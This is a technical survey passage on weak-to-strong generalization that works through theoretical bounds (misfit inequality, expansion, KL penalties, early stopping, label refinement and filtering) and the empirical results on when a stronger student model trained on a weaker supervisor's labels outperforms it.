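The student did much better than the rule on negative reviews. It did slightly worse on positive reviews, where expansion was weaker and the bound allowed for no improvement. Coverage expansion depends on a similar condition, which links the unlabelled reviews to both the correctly and the wrongly labelled ones. The student's worst error on unlabelled reviews was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, far lower than the error from guessing. But the evidence comes from one dataset and one rule. The measured values of c are also estimates, because searching every possible set for the one that expands least is intractable, so there could be a set that expands less than those found.

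Lang and colleagues suggest fitting the weak labels while keeping the student as consistent as possible across neighbours, which would be a consistency-based objective. The example shows that its main risk is making the student less accurate when most of a question's neighbours have wrong labels.

### The misfit inequality

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study tasks in which the answer is a number, such as a molecule's solubility, and need no notion of similar questions. They measure error as the average squared difference between two sets of predictions. The student keeps its pretrained representation fixed and learns only a final layer on top of it. Changing this layer lets the student produce only some sets of predictions, and V denotes the collection of those sets.

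They assume that V is convex, meaning that if the student can produce two sets of predictions, it can also produce any weighted average of them. A linear final layer has this property. They also assume that V contains the true answers, and that training finds the member of V closest to the weak labels. It then follows that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

where misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the weak labels. If the supervisor's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06.

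The proof uses the geometry of projection. Write w for the supervisor's predictions, s for the student's and t for the true answers. Let ‖a − b‖² be the average squared difference between a and b, and ⟨a, b⟩ the average of their product. The student's predictions are the projection of w onto V, the point of V that lies closest to w. Squaring both sides of w − t = (w − s) + (s − t) gives

‖w − t‖² = ‖w − s‖² + ‖s − t‖² + 2⟨w − s, s − t⟩

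The left side is the supervisor's error. The first two terms on the right are the misfit and the student's error, so the inequality holds as long as the last term isn't negative.

To check this, move a small fraction λ of the way from s towards t. Both points are in V, and V is convex, so the new point s + λ(t − s) is in V as well. It can't be closer to w than s is, because s is the closest point:

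‖w − s − λ(t − s)‖² ≥ ‖w − s‖²

Expanding the left side, cancelling ‖w − s‖² and dividing by λ leaves

2⟨w − s, s − t⟩ + λ‖t − s‖² ≥ 0

The second term shrinks to 0 as λ does, so the first term can't be negative. This means the lines from s to w and from s to t meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from w to t is then at least the sum of the squared distances from s to w and from s to t.

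The gain disappears when the student can fit the weak labels exactly. In that case w is in V, so the closest point in V to w is w itself, and the student's predictions match its supervisor's. The misfit is therefore 0 and the two errors are equal. OpenAI's team saw nearly this result when they gave a simple student every feature that its supervisor used.

A perfect fit to the weak labels leaves no gain, so the inequality is hard to apply to a large language model under full fine-tuning, which could probably fit almost any set of weak labels if it trained for long enough. Something other than limited capacity has to prevent a perfect fit. Lang and colleagues point to earlier work on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. In that work, students often failed to match their teachers even when they had the capacity to, possibly because of difficulties in optimisation.

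A student that answers at random disagrees with its supervisor often and is usually wrong, so misfit isn't valuable in itself. The inequality covers only the disagreement that remains after the student has fit the supervisor's labels as closely as it can, and only when the student can represent the truth. If the supervisor were perfect and the student couldn't represent the truth, all the misfit would be the student's error, and the inequality would imply a negative error. Charikar and colleagues prove a second version for students that can only approximate the truth, with added error terms that shrink as the representation improves and the number of weak labels grows.

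These conditions also explain why the misfit inequality appears to conflict with the expansion bound, which rises as the student disagrees more with the weak labels. The expansion bound applies to any sufficiently consistent student, however it arrived at its answers, so its disagreements may well be mistakes. The misfit inequality applies to a student that has already reduced its disagreement with the weak labels as far as it could.

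In experiments with synthetic data, the student's gain was almost equal to the misfit. Charikar and colleagues found a similar relationship on three datasets of molecular properties, where small transformers supervised a larger pretrained one. They also used the inequality to choose between students of different supervisors, picking the one with the smallest supervisor's error minus misfit. On a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, this picked the best of eight students. But that student's actual error was 1.07, while its limit under the inequality without the extra terms was 0.90, and the other seven students also exceeded their limits. The method is therefore better at ranking students than at predicting their errors, and it needs true labels to measure the supervisor's error.

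When the team sharply reduced the pretraining data in a synthetic experiment, the larger network learned a worse representation than the smaller one. The larger network then lost accuracy by learning from the smaller one, and the misfit measured how much accuracy it lost.

### Classification and the average supervisor

Most language tasks in this field involve classification, for which squared error is not the usual training loss. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the inequality to a family of measures called Bregman divergences. Each member of the family starts from a convex function φ and measures the gap at x between φ and its tangent at y:

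D(x, y) = φ(x) − φ(y) − ⟨∇φ(y), x − y⟩

The extension to Bregman divergences covers both squared error and KL divergence, and KL divergence brings in cross-entropy. It still requires the set of possible students to be convex, and the classifiers people train in practice don't form a convex set. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore proved another version for weighted averages of k classifiers, with an extra error term that vanishes as k grows.

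Xu and colleagues dropped the convexity assumption altogether, along with the assumption that the student can represent the truth. They consider all the supervisors and students that could have resulted from different training data and different random choices, and compare their average errors:

student's expected error ≤ supervisor's expected error − expected misfit + ε

The cost of dropping the assumptions is the extra term ε, which earlier extensions had left largely unexplained. Xu and colleagues show that it depends on the distance between the student and what they call its posterior mean supervisor. To find this, take the student that training produced, consider every supervisor that could have led to it, and average their predictions according to how probable each supervisor is. If the student's predictions equal this average, ε is 0 and the expected gain is exactly the expected misfit.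 (For KL divergence, the average has to be of a slightly different kind.)

For squared error, the earlier derivation required the term 2⟨w − s, s − t⟩ to be non-negative. If a student's predictions are the average of the predictions of all the supervisors that could have produced that student, then w − s averages to zero for any given student. The whole term then also averages to zero, so the requirement is met on average.

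Suppose two equally likely supervisors answer a question with 0.3 and 0.7, and both lead to a student that answers 0.5. If the true answer is 0.5, each supervisor has a squared error of 0.04 and the student has none. If the true answer is 0.8, the supervisors' average squared error is 0.13 and the student's is 0.09. The student's squared error is 0.04 lower than the supervisors' average in both cases because it has removed the difference between them. When the true answer is 0.8, both supervisors answer too low, and the student keeps the error they share.

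Matching the average supervisor removes errors that vary with chance differences in training, but not a systematic error that every likely supervisor makes. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a related result for linear regression in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, where the student filters out noise left over from its supervisor's training.

Xu and colleagues prove that a student approaches the average supervisor in one simple model, linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The result requires a student much larger than its supervisor and fewer weak labels than the supervisor has weights. In the limit, ε goes to 0 and the misfit approaches B(1 − γ), where B is the variance of each of the supervisor's weights and γ is the ratio of weak labels to supervisor weights. With half as many labels as weights, the expected gain is B/2, and it falls towards 0 as γ approaches 1.

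This result offers a reason why larger students might do better, but the model's assumptions strongly favour them. Under those assumptions, almost everything a single supervisor predicts is due to chance, so a student improves by learning only part of it. Improving on a supervisor that has real knowledge and makes consistent mistakes is harder.

The posterior mean supervisor generally can't be computed, so Xu and colleagues instead trained several supervisors on separate parts of the data and averaged their predictions. On Amazon product reviews, students trained on the averaged labels had consistently lower loss than students of single supervisors. The improvement came mainly from lower variance, the part of the error that changes from one training run to another. Bias, the part that persists across runs, made up much more of the loss.

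### Which errors get through

Misfit can be measured only after the student has trained. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether the similarity between the supervisor's mistakes and those the student makes before training predicts the gain.

Plain agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because accurate models often agree by chance. If two models are each 90% accurate and their mistakes are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on another 1%. Goel and colleagues correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

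similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The similarity measure is 0 for two models whose mistakes are independent, and rises as their mistakes become more alike. It counts two different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question as a disagreement. It also uses the probabilities the models give to each answer, so two models that narrowly favour different answers still count as fairly similar.

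One experiment paired four supervisors of one to three billion parameters with three students of seven to nine billion, and trained the students with the confidence loss on 15 of the language tasks from OpenAI's study. Students improved less when their mistakes before this training were more like their supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this reflects differences in accuracy. A student that starts well behind its supervisor has more room to improve and is also likely to make different mistakes. Controlling for the accuracy gap weakened the correlation to −0.35, which was still statistically significant.

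Goel and colleagues then compared the trained student with its supervisor and with a copy of the student trained on true labels. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the copy got right, the student trained by the supervisor was right 71.9% of the time. It therefore avoided most of the supervisor's mistakes that it had the ability to avoid.

Students also learned from their supervisors. On questions the supervisor got right and the copy got wrong, the weakly trained student was right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge the supervisor had and the student lacked. Some of these correct answers may be due to ordinary variation between training runs, since two copies of the same model can get different questions wrong.

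If supervisors do pass on knowledge, a student trained on true labels isn't the real ceiling. The average accuracies were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on true labels | 86.3% |
| Questions that the supervisor or the student trained on true labels got right | 89.2% |

These averages give a PGR of about 0.46 with the usual ceiling and 0.33 with the higher one. Reaching the higher ceiling would require knowing which of the two models to trust on each question.

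Goel and colleagues found that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more accurate. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. The greater difficulty of some questions explained little of the trend. If it continues, model supervisors will have less to teach a student that it doesn't already know. The comparison didn't include human supervisors, though the team mentions earlier work in which image classifiers trained on more data made mistakes more like people's.

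All of these results are correlations. To show that similar mistakes cause smaller gains, researchers would have to make a model's mistakes less similar without making the model less capable, which is an open problem.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out exactly which errors get through to a simple kind of student, one that finds the best linear fit to the weak labels. They divide the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. Training transmits all of the error that the student can represent and filters out the rest:

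supervisor's error = transmitted error + filtered error

student's error = floor + transmitted error

The floor is the error the student would have even with unlimited true labels. The student beats its supervisor exactly when the filtered error is larger than the floor. If the floor is 0, the student's gain equals the misfit.

Suppose the floor is 2 and the supervisor's error is 5, made up of one component of size 4 and another of size 1. If the student can represent only the smaller component, its error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it can represent only the larger one, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than the supervisor's. The supervisor is equally accurate in both cases. OpenAI's team similarly found in practice that labels of equal accuracy led to very different PGRs when their errors were in different places.

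Choosing supervisors by accuracy can be a mistake, because a student may filter out one supervisor's large errors but copy another's smaller errors in full. A developer who gives the most accurate supervisors the most weight may all but exclude the first supervisor in favour of the second. In an artificial set of supervisors with structured errors, Li and Cai found a rank correlation of only 0.34 between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student, compared with 0.70 for unstructured errors.

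Unlabelled data alone can't show whether a student will outperform its supervisor, however much of it there is. Li and Cai construct two situations that can't be told apart without true labels, because the questions, the two supervisors' answers and the trained students are the same in both. In one, a student trained on the first supervisor's labels does worse than that supervisor, and in the other it does better. The best weighting of the two supervisors is 5 to 3 in one situation and 3 to 5 in the other. Without true labels, no method is guaranteed to beat a coin flip at telling whether training will help.

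A limited number of true labels can be enough to choose between supervisors. The number needed depends on how many supervisors there are, not on the size of the student's representation. These results hold for squared error and linear students, and Li and Cai tested them only on synthetic data.

If the same division applies to language models, training passes on whatever errors the student can represent. A student can probably represent common human errors better than a small model's errors, so OpenAI's warning about human errors would follow.

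### Learning features during training

The misfit inequality of Charikar and colleagues and the exact results of Li and Cai assume the student's representation is fixed. Full fine-tuning changes that representation, and more recent theory examines what the student learns during fine-tuning.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies artificial images in which each class has an easy signal and a hard one, like a dog's face and its tail. The supervisor is a linear model that can use only the easy signals, so its labels are no better than chance on images that contain only hard ones. When an image contains both, the supervisor labels it correctly from the face, and the student, a small nonlinear network, learns from that label to associate the tail with "dog" as well. The student can then correct the supervisor's errors on images that show only a tail.

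This works only if enough images contain both signals. With plenty of data, the student reached almost perfect accuracy on new images while its predictions still differed from some of the weak labels. But when training continued until the student fitted every label, its error rose back to about the supervisor's level, which is one argument for stopping early. The student in this model has no pretraining and learns the hard signal from the weak labels, so a student can sometimes beat its supervisor without prior knowledge.

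In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) model elicitation from a pretrained student, treating each task as a direction in the space of inputs. Pretraining has narrowed the search for each direction to a small region, called a subspace, but hasn't identified the direction itself. Training on the supervisor's scores then finds the right direction for the target task. The number of examples needed grows roughly as s^1.5, where s is the dimension of the subspace, and doesn't depend on the much larger dimension of the input.

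The student also keeps the features it uses for other tasks, as long as it has more neurons for each of those tasks than for the target. By contrast, ordinary fine-tuning on the target task's true scores, with inputs drawn from the whole space, destroys other tasks' features that resemble the target's.

These guarantees apply only to a supervisor that has already found the target direction almost exactly, and the supervisor's errors limit the precision they guarantee for the student. Awano and Suzuki therefore explain how weak labels can bring out a latent skill with few examples, but not how a student corrects its supervisor's mistakes.

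## Limiting how far weak labels can move the student

If pretraining has already taught the student much of the task, the simplest conservative objective keeps the student close to the pretrained model. Developers can stop training before the student has fitted all the weak labels, freeze most of the student's weights, or add a penalty that grows as the student's answers move away from the pretrained model's.

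Freezing most of the weights loses some accuracy, as the linear probes of Burns and colleagues showed. Early stopping requires choosing when to stop, and weak labels are a poor guide to that. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy on the weak labels peaked gave only about a third of the PGR gain that stopping based on true labels would have given.

### A penalty that acts as a prior

The penalty is usually a KL divergence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse the version that reinforcement learning from human feedback uses, where a reward r(x) scores each possible answer x. Write π₀ for the pretrained model's probabilities and π for the trained model's. Training then maximises

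average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. An older name for this recipe was "conservative fine-tuning". With no penalty, the best the model can do is put all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer. With the penalty, the best probabilities are

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x) ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z makes them add up to 1. This follows from rewriting the objective as β log Z − β × KL(π, π*). The first term doesn't depend on the trained model, and the second is at its largest, 0, when π equals π*.

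Bayes' rule has the same form, since it multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the result. Here the pretrained model is the prior, and the reward divided by β gives the strength of the evidence, so a large β means a modest update. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes training with no penalty as an infinite update that treats the reward as absolute truth.

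Korbak and colleagues argue that this view separates two ways training can go wrong. Developers can aim for the wrong π*, or aim for the right one and fail to reach it. But the view gives little help with choosing β. For weak labels, β ought to depend on how reliable the supervisor is, which developers may not know on the questions that matter most.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set KL distance. For the same distance, the penalty lets a model gain more of the reward it is trained on than early stopping does, but no more of the reward people care about. If weak labels behave like that imperfect training reward, the penalty would help the student agree with its supervisor without making it more accurate.

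### Counting the same evidence more than once

Suppose a student gives a statement a 0.9 probability of being true, and a supervisor that is right 70% of the time labels it "false". The student's odds for "true" start at 9 to 1. The supervisor is 7/3 times as likely to give this label if the statement is false as if it is true, so the odds become 9 × 3 to 1 × 7, or 27 to 7. The student should still favour "true", but lower its probability from 0.9 to about 0.79.

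A KL penalty can produce exactly this update. If the answer "false" earns a reward of 1 and "true" earns 0, a β of about 1.18 makes exp(1 ÷ β) equal to 7/3. Plain fine-tuning, by contrast, keeps pushing the student towards "false" for as long as training lasts.

Suppose the training data contain the label three times. If three supervisors reached it independently, the odds become 9 × 27 to 343, so the probability of "true" falls to 0.41 and the student should change its answer. If the three labels are copies of one judgement, they provide no more evidence than a single label, and the probability should stay at 0.79. A training procedure that adds up the labels gives 0.41 in both cases. Dividing β by three has the same effect as counting each label three times.

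Exact duplicate examples are easy to remove, but partly redundant ones are harder to spot, because a supervisor with one misconception may mislabel a hundred related questions, and each wrong label looks like independent evidence. The strength of the penalty should therefore depend on both the supervisor's accuracy and how correlated its errors are.

### Whether a strong enough student will copy anyway

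One argument, from November 2025, is that restrictions like these may only delay imitation. The student can be thought of as choosing between hypotheses about where its labels came from. If the student is strong enough, one of its hypotheses will predict the supervisor's answers, including the mistakes. No other hypothesis fits the labels better, so with enough labels the student will choose that one.

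In the argument, a coin example explains why students don't already do this. Suppose the supervisor thinks it equally likely that a coin always lands heads and that it always lands tails. If each label is a separate sample from its predictions, the labels will be a mix of heads and tails, like the flips of a fair coin. A student with only the supervisor's two hypotheses can't reproduce these labels, because a mix of heads and tails rules out both. It needs a third hypothesis, that the coin is fair.

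A student therefore needs to be considerably stronger than its supervisor to imitate it exactly, much as a computer needs far more power than an old games console to emulate one. The example depends on the supervisor drawing each label separately. If the supervisor picked one hypothesis and kept to it, the labels would be all heads or all tails, which the student could match.

On this account, students beat their supervisors in a middle range, where they know more than their supervisors but can't yet model them well. So far, the evidence on size goes against this, since Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. But those students had fairly few labels, and the argument is about students with many. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite experiments in which Busbridge and colleagues trained language models on other models' outputs. Beyond a certain number of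 labels, the students overfitted to their teachers and the gain shrank towards zero, even when the gap in capability was large.

The proposed remedy starts with soft updates, which multiply the odds by a fixed factor instead of treating the label as certain, as an ordinary Bayesian update does. Doubling odds of 2 to 1, for example, raises a probability from 2/3 to 4/5. Soft updates alone only slow the student down, because enough doublings can overcome any prior. The proposal therefore also makes each new label count for less, so that the total evidence from the supervisor never exceeds a fixed amount.

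The earlier example shows the difference. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each further "false" label counts half as much as the one before. The student's probability for "true" is then:

| Number of "false" labels | Every label counts in full | Each label counts half as much as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.62 |

With halving, the labels' combined effect never exceeds that of two full labels, so the student's confidence in the statement never drops below 0.62. This protects a student that was right to begin with, but if the statement is false, no number of correct labels will change the student's answer.

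The proposal's central assumption is that, under some measure of a label's influence, a finite total rules out imitation, but the proposal doesn't define that measure. Two labels on unrelated questions should presumably use less of a shared allowance than two labels that reflect the same misconception, but there is no rule for telling these cases apart. The proposal also gives no new reason to expect superhuman performance or good answers on unfamiliar kinds of question.

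### What early stopping can achieve

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analyses the effect of early stopping in detail for simple two-layer networks in which the first layer is random and fixed and only the second is trained. The student has many more neurons than the supervisor. It starts from zero, with no pretraining, and learns from an unlimited supply of the supervisor's predictions.

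Such a student learns different components of those predictions at different speeds. After training for time t, it has learned a share 1 − exp(−ψt) of each component, where ψ is that component's speed. Suppose the true pattern lies in a component with speed 1 and one of the supervisor's errors lies in a component with speed 0.01. At t = 5, the student has learned 99% of the true pattern and 5% of the error. At t = 500, it has also learned 99% of the error, and with further training its predictions converge to the supervisor's.

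Medvedev and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the student can improve on its supervisor. If the target is scaled so that its average square is 1, the student's error is at least three-quarters of the square of the supervisor's error. For a supervisor with an error of 0.04, the student's error is therefore at least about 0.001.

This kind of limit exists because the supervisor understates the target. The supervisor in this model is the best approximation to the target that its few neurons allow. If its error is 0.04, its predictions are 0.96 times the target plus a pattern that is uncorrelated with the target. The missing 4% of the target accounts for 0.04², or 0.0016, of the error, and the uncorrelated pattern accounts for the other 0.0384. Stopping training at the perfect time could remove the whole pattern. But a student that starts from zero can't recover the missing 4%, because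 its labels contain only 0.96 times the target. A pretrained student might already have learned the rest, so the limit doesn't apply to students that start from a pretrained model or that a penalty pulls towards one.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that a well-chosen stopping time can reach the squared error, up to a constant factor. The result covers an infinitely wide student and a target with a single level of complexity. It also assumes that certain formulas for idealised Gaussian features hold for the real network, which the paper's simulations support. Good stopping times fall after the student has learned the target and before it begins to learn the components at the edge of the supervisor's capacity, where most of the supervisor's error lies.

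Targets that mix simple and complex components are harder because the components have different windows. Let d be the number of input dimensions. In one of Oliveira and Paquette's examples, the supervisor has d⁵ neurons, enough to learn both components, and its error shrinks like 1/d³. The square of that error would shrink like 1/d⁶, but the best student's error shrinks only like 1/d⁵. By the time the student has learned the small complex component, it is also copying the supervisor's errors on the large simple one.

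In another example, the supervisor has only d³ neurons, too few to represent the complex component. The student then improves on the supervisor by at most a constant factor, no matter when training stops. A student without pretraining can filter out a supervisor's errors, but it can't add what the supervisor couldn't represent.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a student that does start with some knowledge. They model the truth as a direction, and pretraining as a process that points the student roughly towards it. Close enough to the truth, the pull of training on weak labels satisfies

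pull towards the truth ≥ μ × distance² − φ × distance

where μ measures how strongly true labels would pull the student in and φ how far the supervisor's bias can distort that pull. The right side is positive only while the distance exceeds φ ÷ μ. With μ = 1 and φ = 0.1, training is sure to bring the student closer until it is about 0.1 from the truth, and after that the supervisor's bias can cancel any further progress. This matches the usual pattern of an early gain followed by a plateau.

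Keeping the student close to its pretrained model helps little unless the pretraining was good. Yao and colleagues can prove the guarantee only for students that start within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the true direction, depending on the network, though in simulations students succeeded from as far as about 50 degrees. From a random start, their student learns nothing useful even from true labels. They also fine-tuned hundreds of partly pretrained versions of two families of open language models, Pythia and OLMo. Students from early in pretraining failed to beat their supervisors, and the ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly later in pretraining.

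### Limited data as a restriction

In the model of Medvedev and colleagues, a student that trains to the end always copies its supervisor because it has unlimited labels, but a student with limited labels may not. Oh and colleagues found that early stopping was not strictly necessary in their model when data were scarce. Zeinalpour and Najafi go further and remove every other advantage a student might have. Their student can beat its supervisor even though it has the same capacity, trains by the same rule until it fits every label, and has no penalty.

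Both models are linear, with p weights each. The supervisor learns from noisy true labels, and the student learns from the supervisor's answers to m new questions. If m is at least p, these answers determine every weight and the student is an exact copy of the supervisor. If m is smaller, many sets of weights fit the answers, and training selects the one with the smallest norm. The student then keeps only the part of the supervisor's weights that lies in the m directions its questions cover, and loses the rest, which includes both knowledge and error.

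Whether the loss helps depends on the data. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, the student keeps the same average share, m ÷ p, of the supervisor's knowledge and errors, so it doesn't improve. If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the student keeps more of the high-variance directions. The student improves when the supervisor's knowledge is concentrated in those directions and the supervisor's errors are in others.

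Zeinalpour and Najafi calculate when the student improves for inputs whose variance in the i-th direction is 1/i^α. For α between 1 and 2, the student improves for any m that is a fixed fraction of p. For α between 2 and about 2.4, it improves only if that fraction is above a critical value. With low noise and α in this range, no fixed number of labels is enough as p grows.

In the next model, based on that of Medvedev and colleagues, the student has more features than its supervisor. Either labels or features can now be the scarce resource. When labels are scarcer, the student improves only for a limited range of m, and extra labels eventually eliminate the gain. When features are scarcer, extra labels do no harm, but the student must have enough features. When both are plentiful, the student copies its supervisor again.

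The result is compatible with the argument that strong students eventually imitate their weak supervisors. It shows that a shortage of weak labels can limit how far the student moves, as a penalty would, but only while labels remain scarce. A developer who collects more weak labels to improve a disappointing student could therefore make it worse.

### The bias that remains

The strongest case against this family of methods comes from a theoretical model in which no choice of penalty is good enough. *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) treats the pretrained student as a mixture of concepts, such as personas, each of which it uses some of the time. The trainer wants one of these concepts, and the supervisor demonstrates it, but badly.

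The main example is talking like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon 7B, a small model, answered John Wayne in the style of a pirate. The style was right, but the actor was Paul Newman. A good student model would learn the style and keep its own knowledge of films.

In the mathematical version, each concept is a linear function. Training minimises the squared distance from the weak labels plus a penalty, of strength η, for moving away from the pretrained mixture. The penalty stands for all the restrictions described above: few trainable weights, few passes through the data, and KL penalties. With a biased supervisor,

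error ≥ [1 ÷ (1 + η)]² × W + [η ÷ (1 + η)]² × S + [η ÷ (1 + η)²] × (1 − a)(1 − c)

W is the supervisor's squared bias, and S is the pretrained student's. The variable a is the share of the mixture that already belongs to the correct concept, and c measures how well the supervisor's version of the concept matches the correct one, with 1 for a perfect match.

Only the supervisor's bias remains at η = 0, only the student's remains at a very large η, and values in between mix the two. If W and S are both 0.4, the first two terms add up to 0.2 at η = 1, and the third can only increase the total. Adding more weak labels doesn't lower the bound, because it doesn't depend on how many there are.

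This result proves only that the error can't shrink to zero, so a student could still beat its supervisor. In the example with W and S at 0.4, a compromise can have a lower error than either model alone. The proof also assumes a single supervisor whose errors follow a fixed pattern. If the supervisor's errors are pure noise, training without a penalty is unbiased, though it needs more data than training on true labels would. Awano and Suzuki reach a more favourable conclusion about training on weak labels, and argue that their result justifies early stopping, but their supervisor has almost no bias on the target task.

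Somerstep and colleagues also object to the usual measure of success. They argue that a student should have to outperform both its supervisor and the same model before weak-label training. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed that test when they trained it on small models' solutions to maths problems, and it often became substantially worse.

One method refines the labels before training. The untrained student reads a prompt containing some weakly labelled examples, infers which concept they illustrate, and answers a new question. The student then trains on these new answers instead of the supervisor's. In the pirate test, GPT-3.5 read other pirate-style examples and correctly named Paul Newman, still in a pirate's voice.

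They compared this method with two of OpenAI's, using GPT-4o-mini as the student. One was a chain of increasingly capable models. The other was the confidence loss, which they couldn't run on a model whose weights were private, so they trained on the supervisor's and the student's own answers to every question instead. Another model scored the results out of 10. With Llama 2 7B as the supervisor, the scores on questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, were:

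| Training method | Accuracy of content | Pirate style |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of models | 3.79 | 8.42 |
| Weak labels plus the student's own answers | 7.92 | 2.38 |
| Refined labels | 7.33 | 7.99 |

The first two rows show the trade-off that the bound describes. A student that follows the labels closely learns the style but loses accuracy, while one that stays close to its prior keeps its accuracy but doesn't learn the style. Refinement avoids most of this trade-off here, but style and factual accuracy are unusually easy to separate. On mathematics, refined labels improved GPT-3.5 Turbo but brought only limited gains for GPT-4o-mini.

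Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, prove that refinement also leaves an error that more training data can't remove. When the student reads the examples in its prompt, it shifts probability towards the right concept but generally leaves some on the other concepts. The 2024 bound already contained an error of this kind, which shrinks quickly as the prompt gets longer but stays above zero at any fixed length. In the pirate test, refined students kept their accuracy but didn't fully adopt the persona.

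The later proof uses a more general version of the same picture. The pretrained student already has the correct version of every concept and differs from the ideal student only in how often it uses each one, so training only has to change these proportions. The supervisor has roughly the right proportions, but its versions of the concepts are faulty.

This suggests a third procedure, which takes the proportions from the supervisor and the concepts from the student. It estimates which concepts are present in each model's answers, matches the two sets, and rebuilds the target from the student's versions. Somerstep and colleagues prove that its error does go to zero as data accumulate, provided the concepts are distinct enough to identify and each faulty concept is closer to its own counterpart than to any other. They call it idealised and doubt it would be practical for tasks like mathematical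 reasoning.

They tried a simple version on the pirate task. They sorted GPT-4o-mini's own answers into clusters, picked the cluster most similar to the weak labels, and fine-tuned the model on that cluster alone. The model learned the persona without losing accuracy. They used the weak labels only to choose between behaviours the student already had, not as training targets, so the student never trained directly on the supervisor's factual errors.

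The matching step would be much less safe if the student had a concept of "what this supervisor would say". The weak labels, including their errors, would resemble that concept more than any other, so the procedure would select the student's imitation of its supervisor. The condition that each faulty concept lies closest to its correct counterpart would fail.

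## Training only on the labels that can be trusted

A KL penalty or early stopping limits how much the student learns from correct labels as well as wrong ones. If developers could tell which weak labels were probably wrong, they could ignore those and let the student learn fully from the rest. Methods that attempt this give each weak label a score, usually an estimate of the probability that it is correct. Based on the score, they keep the label, give it less weight or replace it, and then train the student on the resulting labels.

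The score used to choose which labels to trust can't depend on the true answer, which is unavailable for the questions that matter. It can draw on the supervisor's confidence, agreement between supervisors or the student's own knowledge. It can also come from a separate predictor trained on other questions whose answers are known.

### Predicting when the supervisor is right

*Trust Functions* trains such a predictor on the supervisor's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of a language model computes as it processes and generates text. The supervisor first answers questions whose true labels are known. The researchers mark each answer right or wrong, and train a small neural network to predict the mark from the last layer's hidden state at the end of the answer. The network then scores the supervisor's answers to new questions, and the student trains with only the highest-scoring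 answers as labels.

They judge the predictor by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct label scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. In chess, the hidden state at the end of the supervisor's answer gave an AUC of 0.96, but the hidden state at the end of the question gave only 0.74. Much of the evidence about whether an answer is correct therefore appears only after the supervisor has produced the answer.

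The method needs true labels, though not for the questions the student learns from. In chess, AUC rose from 0.76 with 100 labelled puzzles to 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. The chess supervisors also needed true labels, because they often couldn't produce a valid move until they had trained on 10,000 labelled puzzles. In the other domains, the researchers decided how many labels to keep by counting how many the supervisor had got right. A developer without true labels would have to estimate that number.

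They tested three domains: multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, competition mathematics and chess puzzles. For general knowledge, the predictor learned from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and scored labels on five other question sets. For mathematics, it learned from one set of problems and scored solutions to a harder set, and the student's test was the AIME, an American competition. In chess, all the puzzles came from one collection. Within each row below, the trained students all had the same number of examples:

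| Task | Supervisor and student | Before training | Random weak labels | Filtered weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo2 1B, 13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| General knowledge | Qwen3 0.6B, 14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Mathematics | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess | OLMo2 1B, 13B | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Chess | Qwen3 0.6B, 14B | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

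Across all 21 comparisons with a student trained on true labels, the student trained on filtered labels was significantly better in five, significantly worse in seven and not significantly different in nine. Filtering was especially useful where training on unfiltered weak labels made the student worse. Llama 3.1 8B solved 45.8% of a set of maths problems before training, but 43.0% after training on a random selection of labels from Gemma 3 1B. With filtered labels it solved 51.1%, close to the 51.7% it reached with true labels.

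The paper measures the student's improvement from its own score before training, whereas PGR measures it from the supervisor's score. By the paper's measure, the OLMo2 student in the first row recovered 12% of the available gain with random labels and 96% with filtered ones. The corresponding PGRs would be higher, at 0.83 and 0.99, because the student already scored far above its supervisor's 43.1% before training.

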